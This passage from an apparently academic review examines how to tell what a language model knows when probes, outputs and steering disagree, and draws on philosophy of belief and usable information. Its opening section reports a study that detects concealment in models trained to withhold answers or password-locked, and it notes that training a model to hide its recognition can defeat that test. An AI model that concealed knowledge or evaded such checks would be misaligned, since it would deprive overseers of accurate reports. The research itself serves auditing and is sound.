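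Dingeto also checked whether the model uses the recognition direction. Adding it to the activations of a wrong option made Gemma 2 9B choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The direction therefore influences the answer, although adding it usually didn't change the model's choice.

Concealment is harder to catch than these averages suggest, because an auditor has to decide for each wrong answer whether the model is hiding something or doesn't know. On the model that Dingeto had trained to withhold answers, the difference between the scores separated these cases with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.65 for a detector that used only the model's outputs. On the password-locked model, the figures were 0.89 and 0.85, and combining the two gave 0.93.

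Dingeto calls the method "reference-free" because it needs neither a separately trained honest model nor an outside collection of true and false statements. It still needs some correct answers to find w, though ten questions were enough in one test. It also needs a copy of the model from before the training that may have changed it. A developer checking its own unlearning would have that copy, but an outsider might not. Training a model specifically to hide its recognition can defeat the test, so a low score is weak evidence about a model that may have been trained this way.

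A fall in recognition is also weaker evidence of removal than it appears in the table. RMU works by redirecting the model's internal representations of the unwanted material, and the recognition score is computed from those same representations, so it could fall even if much of the information survived in the weights. Other researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten abilities with light fine-tuning, and Dingeto does not dispute this. In this study, knowledge counts as removed if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back. A model that meets this standard may still need far less training to regain the knowledge than one that never had it.

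## What the model knows when the methods disagree

Whether a model still has a piece of knowledge after unlearning depends on what counts as having it. Many papers rely on a short argument that they rarely spell out. Ye and colleagues, for example, report that OLMo 2 models encode rare facts with a separability of 84% but score only 54% when they have to express them. To conclude from such figures that a model knows more than it says, one needs three steps:

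1. A probe can read from the model's activations whether a statement is true.
2. If a probe can read something from the activations, the model represents it.
3. If the model represents that a statement is true, it knows that the statement is true.

Each step is weaker than it looks.

### Readable by whom?

An intercepted message in code contains the enemy's plans, but someone without the key learns nothing from it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to criticise the standard measure of information. Mutual information, written I, assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. For such a reader, processing a text can never add anything:

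I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Let X be the prompt, t(X) the activation the model computes from it, and Y the truth of the statement in the prompt. A reader with no limits could determine Y from X alone by looking up the statement in a complete table of true statements. Such a reader could do this before the model had processed the prompt, so we would learn nothing about the model if the reader also found the truth at layer 15.

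Xu and colleagues therefore restrict the reader to a set V of allowed functions, such as all linear probes:

H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ P(correct value of Y) that a reader in V can achieve using X

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

Suppose half of the statements are true. With no input, the best a predictor can do is assign each verdict a probability of 0.5, which gives a log loss of 1 bit per statement. If a linear probe on the activations always assigns the correct verdict a probability of 0.9, its loss is 0.15 bits, so the activations contain 0.85 bits of information per statement that a linear probe can use. If a linear probe on the prompt's input embeddings can do no better than 0.5, the prompt contains no information that such a probe can use.

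By this measure, computation can increase information, as decryption does. This doesn't contradict the inequality because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, processing creates no new information but can make existing information easier to use. Villuri and colleagues found such an increase in Qwen3-0.6B, which did computation that a linear probe could not have done by itself. The probe's AUROC for whether a conclusion followed from its premises rose from at most 0.60 in the first few layers to about 0.95 from layer 16 onward.

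The result still depends on the choice of reader. Suppose a model represents true statements as (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and false ones as (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe cannot reliably tell them apart, but the product of the two numbers is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Linear readers have some justification, because each part of the next layer begins by multiplying the activations by a matrix. But an MLP can then combine the results nonlinearly, so a model may be able to use information that a linear probe misses. The first step of the argument is therefore sound only for a specified reader.

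### From readable to represented

Word2Vec, a method from 2013, gives each word a single fixed vector based on which words occur near it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which regressions on these vectors predicted the coordinates, population and GDP of countries and cities. This can work without anything like a map in the vectors, because the names of nearby or wealthy places tend to occur in similar texts. The paper reruns published analyses of language models with such vectors in place of activations. It also separates coarse sorting, such as putting cities in the right country, from the finer ordering that a map would require. Similarities between the texts in which places are named might also explain the Bank of England's estimates of county statistics from activations.

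*Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe's high score shows that information is available, but not how much it shapes the representation. Its example is a probe that labels words as nouns or verbs, which may succeed because the activations identify the word and the probe has learned which words are usually nouns.

Herrmann and Levinstein discuss the philosopher Harding's three conditions for a representation of a linguistic property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use them for its task, and they must be able to misrepresent the property. Truth probes have trouble with the last condition. Researchers train them on correct labels, so if a probe calls a false statement true, either the model represents the statement wrongly or the probe has misread the model, and the probe's score counts both as errors.

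Finding a distinct direction in the activations does not establish what the model knows either. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trained one probe for what a model knows about whether a maths problem is solvable and another for what it says. Both probes did well above chance in every model, and they found distinct directions. This suggests that the "knowledge" probe was not just detecting the answer the model was about to give. But it could have been detecting features that unsolvable problems tend to have, such as a missing number.

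### From represented to known

People can learn about the world from a language model, but it does not follow that the model knows what they learn. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a dictionary, which carries information about words, and tracks in the snow, which carry information about the animals that passed, though neither knows anything.

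*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) examines the view that models are a "cultural technology" that, like the printing press, passes on what people have written. A library contains the facts in its books without knowing any of them. It may also contain a book that says the Earth is flat, but that book is no more the library's opinion than a book that says the Earth is round.

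A person can represent something without believing it. Hofweber and colleagues give the example of someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant. Language models similarly represent the views of characters they play. Knowledge requires more than representation, and philosophers and researchers have proposed very different accounts of what else it requires.

### Can a text predictor know anything?

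Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that a language model by itself does not really know anything. When it continues "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with "Burundi", it has only found the words most likely to come next in human text. It continues "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little" in the same way, though that involves no fact about the world. Fine-tuning on human ratings changes little in Shanahan's view, because the model then predicts likely words that raters would also approve of.

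This part of the argument rests on an inference from what training rewards to what the model does internally. Herrmann and Levinstein's comparison with evolution shows why that inference does not follow.

Shanahan also argues that a system can have a belief about the world only if it can revise that belief in light of evidence from the world, and that a bare language model has no contact with anything outside its text. This argument is harder to answer. No probe result could answer it, because it concerns the model's relation to the world and not its activations. But it applies mainly to the bare model. Shanahan accepts that talk of belief becomes more compelling for a larger system that consults outside sources, and many assistants now search the web and run code.

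The requirement also seems too strict for facts already learned. A prisoner in solitary confinement has no way to check which countries border Rwanda, but may still know. Shanahan could reply that the prisoner learned geography while able to look things up and argue with others, and that a model did not learn it that way. On that view, whether a system knows something depends partly on its history, which elicitation methods do not measure.

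### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it is rational and has them. Lederman and Mahowald argue, without assuming that this theory is true, that anyone who gives it some credence should take certain behaviour as evidence of belief. For example, language models seem to invent names for new things and then refer to the things by those names. This has no obvious counterpart in a library, because no earlier author used the name for that thing.

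Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the theory into a measurement. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which the players have secret roles (one of them is the werewolf), and social science experiments with two conditions. For every case, they asked 16 questions about one uncertain fact, such as whether a certain player was the werewolf. Three asked how likely it was and 13 asked for a decision. They then tried to explain all the answers to a case with a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For decisions, the formula was

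log-odds of choosing "yes" on question j = αⱼ + βⱼ × (log-odds of z), with βⱼ > 0

A higher z must make "yes" more likely on every question, but each question can have its own threshold.

They estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80–95% of pairs of answers correctly and explained 60–90% of the variation. Predictions for weaker models were much worse. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, so asking for a probability is a good way to measure z in those models.

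Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. If missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, a risk-neutral agent should act at any probability above one third. It should also accept a bet that wins two points or loses one at any probability of winning above one third. Weaker models often accepted the bet only at a higher probability. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model may still have degrees of belief but express them on inconsistent scales.

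The best argument for this approach is that it explains what a belief is for, which is to let an observer predict what the system will do next. The approach also needs no access to activations. But a kidney-risk calculator that combined a patient's age and blood pressure into one score, and based 16 recommendations on it, would pass the test perfectly. An interpretationist can accept that the calculator has a very simple belief, or require a wider range of behaviour before attributing a belief. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

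If a model concealed a fact by denying it in every reply and acting as if it were false, its behaviour would be equally consistent with a lie and a false belief. An interpretationist could tell the two apart only if the concealed fact affected some other behaviour, as the secret words and instructions did in the experiments on concealment.

It is also unclear whether z is a belief of the model or of a single conversation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) favours a similar definition of belief but warns that a model's beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each one. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers to a case. Many beliefs may therefore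 belong more to a single conversation than to the model.

### Four standards for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model instead, because its behaviour is limited and its activations are fully accessible. They propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like:

| Standard | What it requires | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about settled facts that the model should have learned | Probe scores on new statements |
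| Coherence | It gives consistent results for negations, rephrasings and combinations of statements | The negation test |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works across subjects | Probes trained on numbers and tested on Spanish words |
| Use | The model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, in producing its output | Steering |

Each standard is a matter of degree. Accuracy matters because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since misleading training data could give even a sensible system false ones. But whether a belief is reasonable is much harder to test than whether it is true.

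Their test of use requires more than a change from TRUE to FALSE. Suppose someone wants the cheaper of two record players, one at $50 and one at $75. If a researcher pushes the model's representation of "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsehood, the model should recommend the $75 one as the cheaper. A vector that only promoted the word "False" would not produce this answer. Such tests are difficult to design in general, because how a model uses a belief depends on what else it is doing, such as whether it is trying to inform someone or deceive them.

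One successful experiment is limited evidence of belief, because a result can meet one of the four standards and fail another. A probe can be accurate and fail on negations, and a direction can steer the output without representing truth. The standards include no rule for weighing a high score on one against a low score on another. Herrmann and Levinstein also acknowledge that they require uniformity partly for convenience. A model that tracked the truth in one way for geography and in another for chemistry would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not read them with one probe.

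### Knowledge relative to a reader

Another option is to describe what a model knows only relative to a particular way of measuring it. Villuri and colleagues say that a model knows whether a conclusion is valid to the degree that a linear observer can predict the conclusion's validity from the model's activations, and expresses it to the degree that someone can predict the validity from the model's answer. The ranking measure K in the study of hidden knowledge is similar, since it is always defined for a particular scoring function.

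Under this approach, a probe and an output can disagree without contradicting each other, because they are two measurements of one system. The useful question is how much information one adds to the other. Conditional usable information measures this, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes it as the information that one variable provides beyond another. Suppose a reader who sees only the output probabilities gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.8, for a log loss of 0.32 bits, and a reader who also sees the activations gives it 0.9, for a log loss of 0.15 bits. The activations then add 0.17 bits.

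These definitions are exact, and anyone with access to the model can check the result. But they are very generous. By the same standard, snow would know which animals had crossed it, because an experienced tracker can read their prints. AUROC and usable information are also averages over a set of questions, so they do not show whether the model knows any particular fact in the set. It is accurate to say that a linear reader can recover the information a probe finds, but saying that the model "knows" it invites people to expect the model to act on it as well.

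### Tests borrowed from epistemology

Philosophers disagree about how to define knowledge, and *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) turns five of their definitions into tests for language models. One requires a true belief that fits with everything else the model believes, including whatever follows from it. Another requires a true belief with a justification, such as a correct explanation. A third requires that the belief come from aiming at the truth, a fourth that it lead to correct predictions on relevant matters, and a fifth that the fact be in some internal store of knowledge.

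One example is whether Llama-3-8B knows that platypuses are mammals. The model says that they are mammals and have fur. But it also says that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which implies that platypuses are not mammals. It therefore does not know that they are mammals under the strict definition of true belief. When asked to explain step by step, it gives the features of mammals and says that platypuses count as mammals despite lacking some of them, so it does know under the definition that requires justification. It also passes the predictive test, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is correct in most cases.

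The contradiction may be less serious than it looks. People who know that platypuses lay eggs also say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that mammals generally don't. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs, so the strict definition would leave humans with little knowledge.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists. When asked whether language models know things now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. Most people in both groups (62% and 57%) agreed with the definition that requires aiming at the truth. That definition is also one of the hardest to test, since researchers would have to show why the model came to its answer.

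These tests make claims about knowledge more precise, but most of them presuppose belief. Fierro and colleagues count a model as believing something if it is more confident in it than in the alternatives. When methods give different measurements of the model's confidence, whether it counts as knowing something under these definitions can depend on which method is used.

### What would make a state a belief

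Hofweber and colleagues hold that belief is special because it is supposed to be true. A false belief is defective even if it is useful, whereas a false daydream is not. They argue that pretraining gives a model's states a different purpose, which is to match the training text, so a false picture of the world would not be defective if it predicted that text better. Training for truthfulness can change that purpose, so a fine-tuned model may have beliefs even if the pretrained one did not.

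The distinction decides which models ought to be coherent. A pretrained model has learned from people who contradict one another, and should reproduce their contradictions. A model that aims at truth should not, because the world contains no contradictions. To measure its strength of belief, or credence, in a claim p, Hofweber and colleagues ask "Is it the case that p?" and compute

cr(p) = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

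Assent covers "yes", "sure" and similar replies. If these have a total probability of 0.45, "no" and its equivalents have 0.15, and evasive replies have the remaining 0.40, the credence is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75.

The formula doesn't guarantee that a model's credences in p and in not-p add up to 1, but there is a well-known argument that they should. Suppose they are 0.7 and 0.5, and we score them by the sum of their squared distances from the truth, where lower is better. The score is 0.34 if p is true and 0.74 if p is false. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 score 0.32 and 0.72, which is better either way, so a system that aims at the truth has a reason to avoid the first pair.

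Hofweber and colleagues say that their measure does not work for models that lie, because it infers belief from the model's replies. They also hold that training text can give a model's states the aim of truth if the text is true by design, but not if it just happens to be true. Oddly, two developers could then use the same text for different reasons and end up with identical models, only one of which had beliefs, and no measurement of the models could show which one. Human ratings are also a problem, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, because raters reward what they think is true. A reporter that simulates human judgement, as in the Alignment Research Center's diamond example, would score well with such raters.

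### Perhaps there is no single fact

In people, the signs of knowledge usually appear together. Someone who knows that the shop closes at five will say so when asked, leave home in time, and be surprised to find it open at six. We use one word for all of this because we rarely need to separate the parts. In a language model, one sign can appear without the others, and once researchers have described each one, there may be nothing further to discover. Shanahan makes a related point in a footnote. When we ask whether a system "really" knows something, we may be asking whether we still want to use the word after learning how the system works. The question need not assume a metaphysical fact of the matter.

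The view that there is no single fact about what a model knows perhaps explains the disagreements too easily. Methods can disagree even when there is such a fact, just as two thermometers can give different readings of the same temperature. Many conflicts between methods have had ordinary causes, such as a misplaced cut-off, a bad prompt or a probe that had learned the conventions of a test. Smolin and Wilder's results also suggest that in capable models one number can account for many kinds of answer. It therefore makes sense to look for measurement errors first, and to conclude that there is no single fact only in the cases where the conflict remains.

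### One lighthouse, eight verdicts

Suppose someone asks a fine-tuned model whether the lighthouse at Carrick Ness opened before 1900. It opened in 1887, so the answer is yes. (The lighthouse and all the numbers are made up.)

- The model answers "No". It gives "No" a probability of 0.60 and "Yes" 0.20.
- P(True) is 0.52 for the answer "Yes" and 0.49 for "No".
- A probe trained on other historical facts gives the statement that the lighthouse opened before 1900 a probability of 0.93.
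- Adding the probe's direction to the activations raises the probability of "Yes" to 0.21, about as much as adding a random direction.

| Position | Does the model know? | Reason | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodability argument | Yes | The probe reads the right answer | A text-only classifier that does as well as the probe |
| Scepticism | No | The model only stores information, like an encyclopedia | A larger system that checks its claims against the world |
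| Pattern in behaviour | Probably not | The answers show no settled belief in the right date | Many other replies that make sense only if the lighthouse is that old |
| Four standards | Not shown | The probe is accurate, but there is no sign of use | A different edit that changes the answer and its consequences |
| Relative to a reader | Yes for the probe, no for the output | Each reader gets its own verdict | Nothing, except a change of reader |
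| Definitions from epistemology | No on most of them | The model is not confident of the right answer | A better prompt that shows high confidence |
| Belief as aiming at truth | No | The credence in the right answer is 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 | Evidence that the model is lying |
| No single fact | The question has no further answer | The four results are all there is to report | A measurement error that explains the conflict |

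Some of these verdicts differ only in what they mean by "know". A sceptic and a researcher who defines knowledge relative to a reader could agree on every measurement and on what the model will do next. Others lead to different predictions. If the model has a belief-like representation of the lighthouse's age, it should affect some of the model's answers, for example when someone asks it to order five lighthouses by age or to say whether Queen Victoria could have attended the opening. If it has no such effect, the probe is probably predicting the date from something else, such as the style of the lighthouse's name.

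The failed steering should count for less than the other results. The model may also hold the information somewhere else, the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, and the direction that works best for reading an answer often works badly for steering. Models given no worked examples also commonly put P(True) near 0.5 for both answers, so that result may reflect the prompt more than what the model knows about the lighthouse. The most reasonable conclusion is that a linear probe can use information in the activations to get the right answer, but nobody has yet shown that the model treats that answer as true.

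### Where nobody knows the answer

The lighthouse case was easier than the cases that matter most, because someone could look up the date. Without the date, the model's answer of "no" would conflict with the probe's output of "yes", and no one could tell whether the probe was right.

A better overall record can be a weak guide to whether the probe or the model is right when they disagree. On yes–no questions, if the two are equally accurate overall, the probe must be right in exactly half of their disagreements, however accurate they both are. In Villuri and colleagues' tests of a 4-billion-parameter model, the probe was right on 95.0% of the 1,200 logic problems and the model on 93.2%. But on the 82 problems that the model got wrong, the probe was right only 63.4% of the time, or about 52 times. Its overall error rate implies that it was also wrong on about 30 problems that the model got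 right. So the probe was right in about 52 of their 82 disagreements, or 63%, compared with 95% overall. The 63% figure can be calculated only because the researchers knew all the answers.

Herrmann and Levinstein list claims for which nobody has such an answer key, including that Keynesian economics is broadly correct, that humans have free will and that most people won't benefit from taking multivitamins. These are the claims on which we would most like to know what a model thinks, but researchers have to train and test the probe on settled facts instead. Among settled claims, the true ones also tend to be easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. A probe that tracked any one of these three properties would therefore get the same score, but the different probes could classify the multivitamin claim in opposite ways.

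The other standards help only in part. Coherence can be tested without an answer key. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model that believes it is even should not also believe it is odd. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest using such claims to check calibration too, since a model has no basis for confidence in either answer. But what scientists accept is also mostly coherent, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that features unrelated to truth can satisfy a consistency test. Showing that a model uses a representation does not settle the matter either, because a representation of what scientists accept is useful for predicting text.

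Herrmann and Levinstein place most of their hope in uniformity. If one direction separates true from false in geography, arithmetic, chemistry and logic, it may do so in nutrition as well. Such uniformity would be evidence that the direction tracks truth, and it would rule out many features that are specific to one subject. But researchers can confirm the direction only in subjects where people know the answers, and a direction for "people have established this" would separate true from false equally well in all of those subjects.

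The model may also have no answer. In Ye and colleagues' tests of the largest OLMo 2 model, a linear probe scored 71–78% on facts from the training data and about 51% on events after the data ends. The lower score is what we should expect when the model has no answer for the probe to find. For an open question in economics, though, no one can say in advance whether the model has worked out an answer that people have missed or has only absorbed their disagreement.

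To test whether a truth probe tracks truth or accepted opinion, a researcher could train a model only on text written before some discovery, when the evidence was in print but most experts had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The researcher would then apply the probe to the disputed claim. If the probe's results matched the later discovery on many such claims, it would be tracking something other than what the experts believed. If they matched the experts' view, the researcher would not know whether the probe had tracked expert opinion or the model had never worked out the truth.
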